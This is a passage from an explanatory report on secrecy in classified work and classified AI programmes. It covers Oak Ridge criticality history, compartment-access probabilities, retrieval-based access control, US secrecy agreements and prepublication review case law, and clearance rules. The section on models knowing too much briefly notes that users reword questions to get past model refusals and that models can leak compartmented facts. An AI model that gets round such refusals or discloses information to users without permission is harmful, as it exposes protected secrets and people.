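Oak Ridge is a clearer case because the missing information there concerned safety. Plants at the site separated uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. If too much uranium-235 comes together, it starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, which physicists call criticality. In a factory, the burst of radiation can kill people nearby, though the reaction would not cause an explosion the size of an atomic bomb's.

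According to Feynman, the problem came to light by accident. Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, although Los Alamos had sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified the uranium. They said they would, and he asked whether it would then explode.

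The Army had considered the danger and wrongly ruled it out. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, which Feynman put at about 20 kilograms, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far better at causing a chain reaction. In water, Feynman said, less than a tenth of that amount could be enough, and perhaps only a hundredth. The staff could not correct the mistake, because senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not even know what they were making.

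Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where the uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place. Robert Christy's group dealt with solutions in water, and Feynman's dealt with dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went.

He found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes stacked against the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks had to count as one. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

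An officer then told Feynman that the colonel in charge wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand. Before Feynman left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the right technical people were missing from the meeting, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman now adapted that warning and said that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

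Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plants. When Feynman returned a few months later, they had planned a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. He pointed at a symbol on a blueprint, unsure whether it was a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had identified a real fault.

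Feynman told the story as entertainment, with himself as the hero, but other sources support its outline. *Searching for a response (2019)*, a study of his wartime work on amplifiers, confirms that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the visit to 1944 and places it at Y-12, one of the site's separation plants. Feynman is the only source for his conversations with the Army.

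A lack of experimental data also contributed to the danger. In a history reprinted in the Los Alamos training manual *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), Hugh Paxton, a criticality specialist at the laboratory, explained that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality, because the necessary experiments could not begin until there was enriched material to test. An Oak Ridge team carried out some of the earliest experiments on uranium accumulating in a plant in early 1946. Even without secrecy, Oak Ridge would have had to rely on calculations in 1944. But the effect of water on neutrons was, in Feynman's words, "elementary stuff" at Los Alamos, and the Army's reasoning was wrong because compartmentalisation had kept that knowledge from Oak Ridge.

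Paxton also agreed with Feynman about rules. In a 1972 report he argued that detailed safety instructions from a distant authority make people less alert, because they assume that someone else is looking after them.

Still, knowing the physics was not enough to keep people safe. The Los Alamos scientists who did criticality experiments knew more about the danger than anyone. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021), a study of that work, discusses the world's first four criticality accidents. One of them killed Louis Slotin, who had been advising the Oak Ridge team. Y-12 had its own accident in June 1958, when someone added wash water to a uranium nitrate solution. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in that solution, about an eighth of the amount that Feynman said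 the Army had in mind.

### Which parts of AI development can be separated

A secret AI programme could put its training data, code, weights, evaluations and uses into different compartments. Much of the work would continue without difficulty. One team can clean data without a copy of the model, engineers can write training code and try it on public text, and testers can query a model through an interface without access to its weights. Sella Nevo, who led a report on AI security by the research organisation RAND, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. By his account, the strictest security would apply only to small groups.

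Nevo was discussing how to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. Finding faults requires different access, because a tester can work without a copy of the weights but needs to know what the model was trained on and what people will use it for. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| What a person must see together | Fault that neither part reveals alone |
|---|---|
| Training data and evaluations | The data contain the test questions, so the scores are too high |
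| Evaluations and uses | Testers checked how well the model summarises reports, but officers use it to rank targets |
| Training data and uses | The model learned from images of deserts, and analysts use it on forests |
| Code and evaluations | Engineers removed a safety filter after the tests |
| Uses at two agencies | Each agency treats the other's AI-written report as independent confirmation of its own |

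In each case everyone could do their own job correctly. A tester who does not know how the military will use a model is in a similar position to the staff at Oak Ridge. The tester can run every test on the list but cannot tell that an important one is missing.

Some separation improves testing by keeping the test questions from the people who train the model. But the questions may already be in the training data from another source, and only a person or software tool with access to both can check. A programme can keep the training and testing teams apart and still appoint one reviewer to compare their material.

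### The chance that somebody notices

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of compartments each person can enter. In this invented example, a programme has 12 compartments and 40 people, and it assigns each person to compartments at random and independently of everyone else. The programme has a fault that only someone in both of two particular compartments can see.

Twelve compartments make 66 possible pairs. If each person is in two compartments, the chance that a given person has the pair needed to see the fault is 1 in 66. The chance that none of the 40 people has it is (65/66)⁴⁰, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one of them can see the fault is about 46%. A person in four compartments has six pairs, which raises the individual chance to 6 in 66, or 1 in 11. The chance that at least one of the 40 can see the fault is then 1 − (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 98%.

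| Compartments per person | Chance that a given person sees both parts | Chance that at least one of 40 does | Average number of people in each compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 66 | 46% | About 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 22 | 84% | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 11 | 98% | About 13 |

The last column shows the loss of security. Going from two compartments per person to four doubles the number of people who could leak any given secret, and a spy among the 40 would have access to a third of the programme instead of a sixth.

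Real programmes tend to give a person access to related compartments rather than assigning people at random, so somebody will probably notice a fault between two closely related ones. A fault between compartments that nobody thinks are connected is much more likely to go unseen, and the danger at Oak Ridge was of this kind. Counting senior officials who have access to everything would raise the calculated chance to 100%, even if they never looked at the details.

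The calculation also assumes that anyone who sees both parts will recognise the fault. If each person has an even chance of recognising it, the 46% falls to about 26% and the 98% to about 84%. Anyone who does recognise it still has to report it to someone with the authority to fix it and permission to hear about it. On the other hand, two people in different compartments might find the fault together if the rules let them compare notes, as the colloquia at Los Alamos did.

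A programme can get most of the benefit without doubling everyone's access, by choosing the pairs of compartments where a fault would do most harm and giving one competent person access to both. This works only for connections somebody has thought of in advance, so it would probably catch test questions in the training data more reliably than a danger like the one at Oak Ridge.

### When the model knows too much

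Conversely, an AI model trained on documents from several compartments could reproduce facts from one for a user cleared only for another. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, says that if every analyst has such an assistant, "compartmentalization goes out the window." He gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who could ask for the real names of US agents in Asia.

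Developers can train a model to refuse such questions, but users often find wordings that get past a refusal. Administrators also cannot lock a compartment inside the model, because its weights do not hold each compartment's information in a fixed place. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the situation "a Catch-22" because a model with too much information is a danger and one with too little cannot do its job.

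One solution is to train a separate model for each compartment. In the invented programme this would mean training, testing and updating 12 models, each with less data to learn from than a shared one. None of them could combine facts from two compartments, even for a user who had access to both. Training a model for each combination of compartments would solve that, but there are 66 possible pairs and 495 possible sets of four. The programme would need only the combinations its 40 staff hold, but that could still mean as many as 40 models.

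The more common solution is to keep secrets out of the model's weights through retrieval-augmented generation. An agency puts its documents into separate libraries and gives each user access only to those they are permitted to see. When the user asks a question, software searches those libraries and passes the relevant passages to an ordinary commercial model, which writes an answer from them. The system can then delete the question, the passages and the answer. The Iraq analyst could ask how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, but would find nothing about agents in China, because the analyst's library has no documents on them and the model was never trained on any.

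This protection fails if the model has already trained on secrets from elsewhere, as it might under the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. It also depends on correct labels. If a clerk puts a document in the wrong library, the software will show it to the wrong people much faster than they could have found it in paper files. Staff also have to convert old files into searchable form, keep each user's permissions up to date, and check that deleted material is gone.

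There is little public evidence about what this approach costs or how often it fails. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, a company that sells such a system to the Pentagon, estimated the market at about $2 billion. According to German, 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, so the method is practical enough for wide use. But Chaillan and Raymond both built businesses to address this problem, and neither gave a figure for errors or leaks.

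Even a filter that works perfectly stops the model from finding connections between compartments. A report on Iraq and a report on China might together reveal a smuggling route that neither shows alone, and an assistant with access to only one of them would miss it. An agency could let a few people with access to both compartments run searches across them. It would then have to decide who may read each answer, since any answer could reveal information from either compartment.

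## What researchers promise not to say

Before the US government shows a researcher anything classified, it asks them to sign a secrecy agreement that normally lasts for life. The basic agreement is Standard Form 312. People who need sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence material that agencies keep in compartments, also sign Form 4414. The CIA and some other agencies add their own agreements.

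### The two standard forms

Signers of the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312, 2013 edition) promise never to pass classified information to anyone without verifying that the recipient is authorised to receive it or getting written permission. The promise covers spoken and written information, marked or unmarked. An engineer who finds a weakness in a military model therefore cannot treat it as public just because nobody has stamped the report yet. An engineer who is unsure must ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

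The duty ends only if the government releases the signer in writing. A signer who breaches it can lose their clearance and their job, and any money they earn from disclosing secrets belongs to the government. The government can also prosecute them or ask a court to block publication. The form does not override the laws that protect people who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

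Form 4414 also requires signers to submit writing for review. According to *Edgar v. Haines*, a 2021 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, this covers anything, including fiction, that contains or claims to contain compartmented information, describes activities related to it, or seems to derive from it.

A 2024 directive on review required the intelligence agencies to make their future agreements consistent with it, so a researcher who joins now may sign different wording. People bound by an older agreement can ask to replace it.

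### The criminal law behind the forms

No single US statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Prosecutors choose from several, and Standard Form 312 warns signers about them. These matter most to a researcher:

| Section of title 18, US Code | What it forbids | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 793 | Gathering, passing on or losing national defence information | 10 years |
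| 794 | Giving defence information to a foreign government | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years |
| 1924 | Removing classified documents in order to keep them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
| 641 | Stealing government records or other property | 10 years |

Section 793, part of the Espionage Act, carries a fine, up to 10 years in prison, or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of National Security Information*. The Act dates from 1917, before the modern classification system, and its wording refers to national defence rather than to classified documents. Despite its name, prosecutors have used it against officials who gave documents to reporters. An engineer could break Section 1924 without disclosing anything, for example by taking secret test results home to keep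 on a laptop.

### One paper's route through review

Prepublication review is the duty to submit writing or talks to the government before anyone without a security clearance sees them. Intelligence Community Directive 711, signed in July 2024, sets common rules for the US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, issued the directive and still listed it in July 2026. The directive covers work that people do in a personal capacity, including scholarly papers, talks, social media posts and CVs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance, *PrePublication Review*, makes clear that contractors must comply as well as officials.

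In an invented example, an engineer at a contractor has adapted a language model for an intelligence agency. She writes a conference paper in her own time on how to stop models confusing people's names in long documents. All her experiments use public data, but she mentions in the introduction that she first came across the problem in her classified work, and one table gives results for five languages.

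She must first decide whether to submit the paper. The directive's test is whether a "fully-informed person" with access to the intelligence might reasonably think that the paper contains it or derives from it. Some readers took this to mean they had to submit everything, since nobody can know what a fully informed person would conclude. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) narrowed the test. An author who thinks the material is unclassified must still submit it if an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree, but need not if there is a factual basis for believing that no such person would. The engineer's introduction links the paper to secret work, so she should submit it.

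She needs approval from the agency that sponsored her access before she shows a draft to a peer reviewer, an editor or an uncleared co-author. This is awkward in machine learning, where university and company researchers often write papers together. A university co-author could send her text, but she could not send back her own draft until the agency had approved it. Because she works for a contractor, she may first have to ask its security office which agency that is.

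The agency aims to review a paper within 30 business days. If a second agency has an interest in the subject, the first should pass the paper on within 10 business days and the second should reply within 15. That leaves five business days to settle any disagreement. If the review runs late, the agency must explain the delay and send an update every four weeks, but there is no final deadline.

She then receives a single written answer that says which passages she can publish, which she must change and which she must remove. The agency would probably let her publish the method and the results on public data. It might delete the sentence about her classified work, because it shows what the agency uses language models for. It might also ask her to change the languages in the table if they pointed to the countries it watches. Reviewers can also ask her to remove unclassified information that other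 laws restrict, such as export-controlled technology.

If the agency refuses, she has 60 business days to appeal to a different official, who should decide within 30. If she appeals on the day of the refusal and both officials meet their targets, she will have a final answer 12 weeks after submitting the paper. Conference peer review moves faster, and authors often have only about a week to answer their reviewers. If her reply draws on the secret work in a new way, she has to submit her reply to the agency too. Under the directive, agencies should handle short, urgent requests quickly, but it sets no deadline.

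The intelligence agencies may not discipline a researcher for publishing what they have approved. The Justice Department can still prosecute her, though it would probably take the approval into account.

Pentagon work outside intelligence follows separate rules. The department advises people to submit their writing at least 10 working days before publication for papers and 30 for books, and it checks them for export-controlled as well as classified information.

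Most of the public data on review delays comes from people who sued over book manuscripts. The Fourth Circuit recorded that Timothy Edgar, a former ODNI employee, waited from October 2016 to January 2017, and Richard Immerman, also formerly of ODNI, from January to July 2013. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, usually waited less than two months, but his ninth book took 11 months. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* adds that Mark Fallon, a former Navy criminal investigator, waited months for his manuscript, which came back with 113 redactions. Immerman appealed and could then publish about 80% of what the agencies had first removed from his book.

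These authors went to court because they were unhappy with the process, so their waits are probably longer than average, and a conference paper is much shorter than a book. Still, the result of Immerman's appeal suggests that first reviews can remove far more than they need to. The CIA alone was handling thousands of submissions a year by the mid-2010s. Agencies must now report their numbers to ODNI every year, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

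### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

American courts usually refuse to stop a publication in advance. They have made an exception for people who signed secrecy agreements, beginning with *United States v. Marchetti* (1972).

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and signed a secrecy agreement when he joined. After leaving, he wrote a novel about a fictional spy agency, criticised the CIA in a magazine, and offered publishers an article that the government said contained secrets. The Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring him to submit his writing for approval, but limited it to classified information and barred the CIA from blocking anything already public. Marchetti kept the right to criticise the agency like any other citizen. The court thought the CIA should answer within 30 days, and that an author should be able to challenge a refusal before a judge. The judge could ask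 whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, but not whether an official had been right to classify it. One of the three appeal judges disagreed on the last point.

Marchetti then wrote a book with a co-author. The government demanded 339 deletions but reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

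Frank Snepp, another CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. Before the Fourth Circuit, the CIA did not claim that the book disclosed anything classified. The Supreme Court nevertheless held, 6–3, in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had breached a duty of trust by skipping review. It imposed a constructive trust on his earnings, so the law treated the money as the government's. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*, one reason was that the government might have to reveal more secrets in court if it had to prove what harm a book had done.

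Under Justice Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), failing to submit covered material for review is a breach even if the published text contains nothing secret. A conference paper earns no royalties, so forfeiting profits would hardly affect its author. For most researchers, losing a clearance is the more serious threat.

The third case challenged the review system as a whole. Edgar, Immerman, Goodman, Fallon and a former Marine officer, Anuradha Bhagwati, argued that the rules were too vague and gave officials too much power to suppress speech. A district court dismissed the suit in 2020, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2021. It held that review was a reasonable way to protect secrets and compared it to a funnel, in which authors submit a wide range of writing but officials redact only the passages that are actually classified or sensitive. The Supreme Court declined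 to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The ruling dealt only with the system in general, so an author can still go to court over a particular deletion or delay.

### A training trick, a criticism and a leaked fact

Suppose an engineer on a classified project discovers a trick that makes any language model train faster. The trick contains no military facts, and a university group could find it next month and publish it freely. But because the engineer found it while working for the government, an official may be able to classify it, although the exemption for basic research favours publication. The engineer should submit a paper on it for review, and has a good chance of approval if the experiments use public data.

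If an official does classify the trick, repeating the experiments at home does not free the engineer to publish it. A paper from the university group probably would not either, because the exception ODNI describes is for facts the government has officially acknowledged. It would be hard to enforce, and may be even harder to follow, but the engineer would also have to avoid explaining the trick to uncleared colleagues in a later job.

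Criticism that contains no secrets is much better protected. An engineer who writes that the military should not rely on language models to choose targets is giving an opinion, and under the Marchetti ruling the government cannot suppress it. But a claim that the programme's safety tests are too easy could help an enemy learn about the model's weaknesses. The engineer would be wise to submit that claim for review, and possibly the opinion too if an older, broader agreement still applies. Under the Snepp ruling, skipping a required review is a breach even if the text turns out to be harmless.

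The restriction on leaked facts is the least intuitive of the three. Anyone without inside knowledge can discuss the press reports on Claude's use in Iran, but a cleared researcher who knows whether they are true may not confirm them. The Fourth Circuit said in Marchetti's case that rumour and speculation do not count as prior disclosure. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the later case over Marchetti's book, it explained that a reporter's claim is quite different from a statement by someone with official knowledge. The Supreme Court quoted the passage with approval in 2022.

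This rule has a sound basis, since a foreign government that doubts a newspaper may believe an insider. But it also silences the people best able to correct a false report. Even citing a leak can be risky. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that ODNI's review policy banned staff from citing leaked material. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ODNI replied that the press had misinterpreted the policy and that it differed little from two earlier ones.

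### The dispute over vagueness and delay

Critics accept that the government may protect secrets but argue that review covers too many people, takes too long and lets officials interfere. *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, welcomed much of the 2024 directive, including its narrower test for what to submit and its duty to hear appeals. Its main complaint was the lack of a firm deadline. Without one, an official who dislikes a manuscript may be able to delay it until it is irrelevant, even if it contains no secrets.

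The journal's example is a book by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser. A career reviewer spent hundreds of hours on it with a colleague and concluded that it no longer contained anything classified. White House officials told her not to issue a decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such reviews began a second one. The directive now requires reviews to be free from political bias and limits who may see a manuscript, but it does not bar political appointees from taking part. Agencies must also record the reason for each deletion, though Just Security points out that they need not share it with the author.

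The Knight Institute has proposed that agencies review texts under 1,500 words within 3 days, texts of up to 10,000 words within 14 days and longer ones within 30 days. Most conference papers would fall in the middle group. Some experts would treat a missed deadline as approval. That would give agencies a reason to hurry, but it could also release a secret whenever an office fell behind. Under a milder proposal, an agency that missed the deadline would lose only its right to discipline the author.

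The government replies that authors are poor judges of what is secret, because a detail that seems trivial to one person can reveal a secret when combined with what somebody else knows. In *Snepp* the Supreme Court accepted that skipping review "impairs the CIA's ability to perform its statutory duties". *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, identifies that passage as central to the later case. ODNI's clarification addresses much of the vagueness objection, but authors still have to guess what an informed professional might think and bear the risk of guessing wrong.

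The government's defence of delay is weaker, though it can fairly say that a long manuscript involving several agencies takes time to review. The Marchetti court treated a prompt reply as a condition of enforcing the agreement, and suggested a limit of 30 days. The directive's target of 30 business days is already longer, and an agency faces no penalty for missing it.

### Inventors who signed nothing

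The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on people who never had a clearance or signed an agreement. The patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes, but one who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

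In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device from unclassified research. The government lifted the order within months, after the university protested. Few orders attract that much attention. According to patent office figures from the early 2020s, about 6,000 were in force, many of them on inventions that the government had paid for.

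The Act takes effect when someone applies for a patent, which limits its use against AI research. Officials have no application to act on when a researcher posts a new training method online without applying for a patent, or when a company keeps its training methods as trade secrets. They could still use the Act against a start-up that applies for a patent on a new chip or an encryption tool.

### What AI companies ask their staff to sign

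AI companies use two kinds of agreement that people often confuse. A non-disclosure agreement protects confidential information such as model weights. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and said the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their equity and released them from the promise, except where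 both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

OpenAI could end these obligations with a message because they were owed to the company.

| Restriction | What it covers | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government secrecy agreement | Classified information | Life | The government, in writing |
| Invention secrecy order | One invention | Up to a year, renewable | The government |
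| Company non-disclosure agreement | Confidential business information | As the contract provides | The company |
| Company non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, true or false | As the contract provides, sometimes life | The company, or both sides if the promise is mutual |

US courts will generally enforce a promise to protect a real trade secret, by awarding damages or ordering the person to stop. They are much less likely to enforce one that conceals a crime or prevents someone from going to a regulator. Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected offence. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to it. No court ruled on whether OpenAI could have taken back the equity, so it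 is unclear how much of the threat was enforceable. The threat may still have deterred people from speaking, since few would risk most of their savings to test it.

A company can restrict criticism more than the government can, because the constitutional right to free speech limits the state but not private employers. The CIA, for example, could not have forbidden Marchetti to criticise it. An engineer who works for a contractor on a classified programme may be free under Standard Form 312 to call the programme badly run, but still break a contract with the company by saying so.

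### British and Chinese rules for individuals

British officials often ask new staff to "sign the Official Secrets Act" as a reminder, but the Act applies whether or not they sign. A minister can also extend the stricter rule for members of the intelligence services to a contractor by notifying them in writing. The maximum sentence under the 1989 Act is two years. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a former intelligence officer could not defend himself by arguing that his disclosures were in the public interest. Two years earlier it had reached a result close to *Snepp* in the case of George Blake, a former intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. It ordered that the government should receive the money still owed to Blake for his memoirs, even though the information in them was no longer secret.

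China's secrecy law controls people's movements as well as their speech. It sorts people in secret posts into three grades. They must sign a secrecy undertaking, and they need approval to travel abroad. During a cooling-off period after they leave the post, they may not freely choose a new job or leave the country. The two American forms restrict what former staff may say but not whom they work for. Leaking state secrets in China can bring up to seven years in prison, and passing them to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence.

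## Who can do the work, and what it does to their careers

Americans cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency or contractor has to offer them work that needs one and sponsor the application. An official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, testified in February 2026 that more than four million people hold US clearances, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

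### From application to decision

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and investigators check the answers. They look at jobs, debts, drug use, criminal record, travel and foreign contacts, and may interview neighbours, friends and former employers. Officials called adjudicators then weigh how serious and recent any problem is, and whether the applicant admitted it.

Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA executive called the agency's process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting". Polygraphs also fail many honest people. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to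 catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. Agencies can investigate further before rejecting anyone, but that takes time.

Contractors' staff wait longest for the adjudicators. In the last three months of 2025 the average was 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). A later update from ClearanceJobs put both higher:

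| Clearance | Opening the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Official reports give a more favourable picture because they emphasise the investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the government's background checks. By the end of March 2026, its investigations averaged 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in over a decade, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Those averages include government staff as well as contractors, and leave out the slowest 10% of cases. The data are also unreliable. GAO found errors and gaps in the statistics that officials use to oversee the process, including a calculation error at DCSA and a lack of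 data on part of the opening stage.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says about 80% of people start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. An AI engineer could do unclassified work in the meantime, but would probably have to wait to join a compartmented programme. Delays still hold up technical hiring. In September 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

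### Citizens only

Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, only US citizens can get a full clearance. An agency with a compelling need for a foreigner's expertise can grant them limited access for a particular project. But they may see only material at a level the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. These conditions make the exception of little use to a Chinese specialist, though it could help a British one.

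This excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, up from 27% and 31% in 2019.

These figures are based on where researchers went to university, not on their birthplace or citizenship, though people often quote them as the share born abroad. Some graduates of Chinese universities have since become Americans and can apply for clearances, while some graduates of American universities came as foreign students and cannot. The sample also leaves out people who work at companies and no longer publish. So the figures show that the field depends heavily on immigrants, but not how many of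 its leading researchers could get a clearance.

A naturalised citizen can qualify for a clearance, but adjudicators look closely at parents or siblings abroad, since a foreign government could put pressure on those relatives. Becoming a citizen usually takes at least five years after permanent residence, and Indian and Chinese applicants can wait many years for permanent residence.

Companies have so far avoided most of the problem by developing models with their ordinary international staff and sending cleared employees to adapt them. The rule would matter much more if a government classified the development of frontier models, because the project would then lose every non-citizen on the original team, including people who knew the model's faults best.

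### Travel, friends and continuous checks

Clearance holders have to keep reporting on their private lives. Under a US directive in force since 2017, they must normally report personal foreign trips in advance, and some trips need approval. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or the exchange of personal information. A researcher might have to report a friendship with a Canadian co-author, or a private trip to Toronto to see them, but usually not a chat with a stranger at a conference.

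Reporting foreign travel and contacts is a regular chore for AI researchers with clearances, because the field is international and several of its main conferences move between countries. Most reports probably lead to nothing, but a researcher who fails to report a trip or friendship can lose their clearance even if it was harmless. Some researchers may stop travelling or avoid close contact with foreign colleagues, though there are no published figures on how many do.

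Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records have largely replaced the old reinvestigations every five or ten years. An alert may reflect a serious undisclosed problem or a clerical error, so someone has to investigate it. The number of DCSA alerts needing investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how the agency handles alerts and asked for better data.

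### What a future employer can see

Universities and AI laboratories judge researchers by their papers, talks, code and references. A hypothetical engineer spends five years making language models more reliable for an intelligence agency. Her best results are secret, so she cannot discuss them at public conferences, and prepublication review may delay her unclassified papers. Her manager can tell a university that she is capable and led a team of six, but cannot explain what problems the team solved. The university can more easily assess a rival candidate with five public papers, even if those papers are mediocre.

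A researcher who already holds a clearance can move between cleared employers more easily. Within the Department of War, accepting someone another office has already vetted takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A contractor facing a 243-day wait to clear a new recruit has good reason to prefer her. But someone away from cleared work for more than about two years has traditionally needed a new investigation. If she takes a three-year university post, she may lose much of this advantage before she has built a public record.

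These pressures follow from the rules, but their size is unknown. No published study appears to have compared the later jobs, pay or publications of AI researchers who did classified work with those of similar researchers who did not. The available evidence comes from other fields, and much of it is testimony.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The best-known case comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Delivering keys safely to thousands of users was expensive. James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, wondered whether users could do without a shared secret. He had read a wartime Bell Laboratories paper about a telephone system in which the receiver added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so only the receiver needed to know the noise.

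In 1970 Ellis wrote an internal report proving that encryption could work in a similar way. His proof used look-up tables far too large to build, so he still needed a practical method. For three years nobody at GCHQ could supply the mathematics, according to Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after leaving a doctorate in number theory. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls that about six weeks after he started, his mentor, Nick Patterson, described a problem to him as a search for a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo. Cocks thought of multiplying large prime numbers and worked out a method at home that evening. He believes it helped that he did not know how many people had already failed.

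The method works with small numbers too. Alice chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the power of 33, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because Alice knows the primes, she can calculate that the power of 7 reverses the process. She raises 31 to that power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper could do the same after splitting 33 into 3 and 11. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to split their product on an ordinary computer.

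In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found a different method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the work but did not use Cocks's method. The method would have been slow and needed special hardware, and Cocks thinks the agency was right to judge it too expensive at the time.

Outsiders soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the prime-number method in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. Cocks told Chalkdust that he learned of their announcement from *Scientific American*. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, when Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but did not reveal the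 secret.

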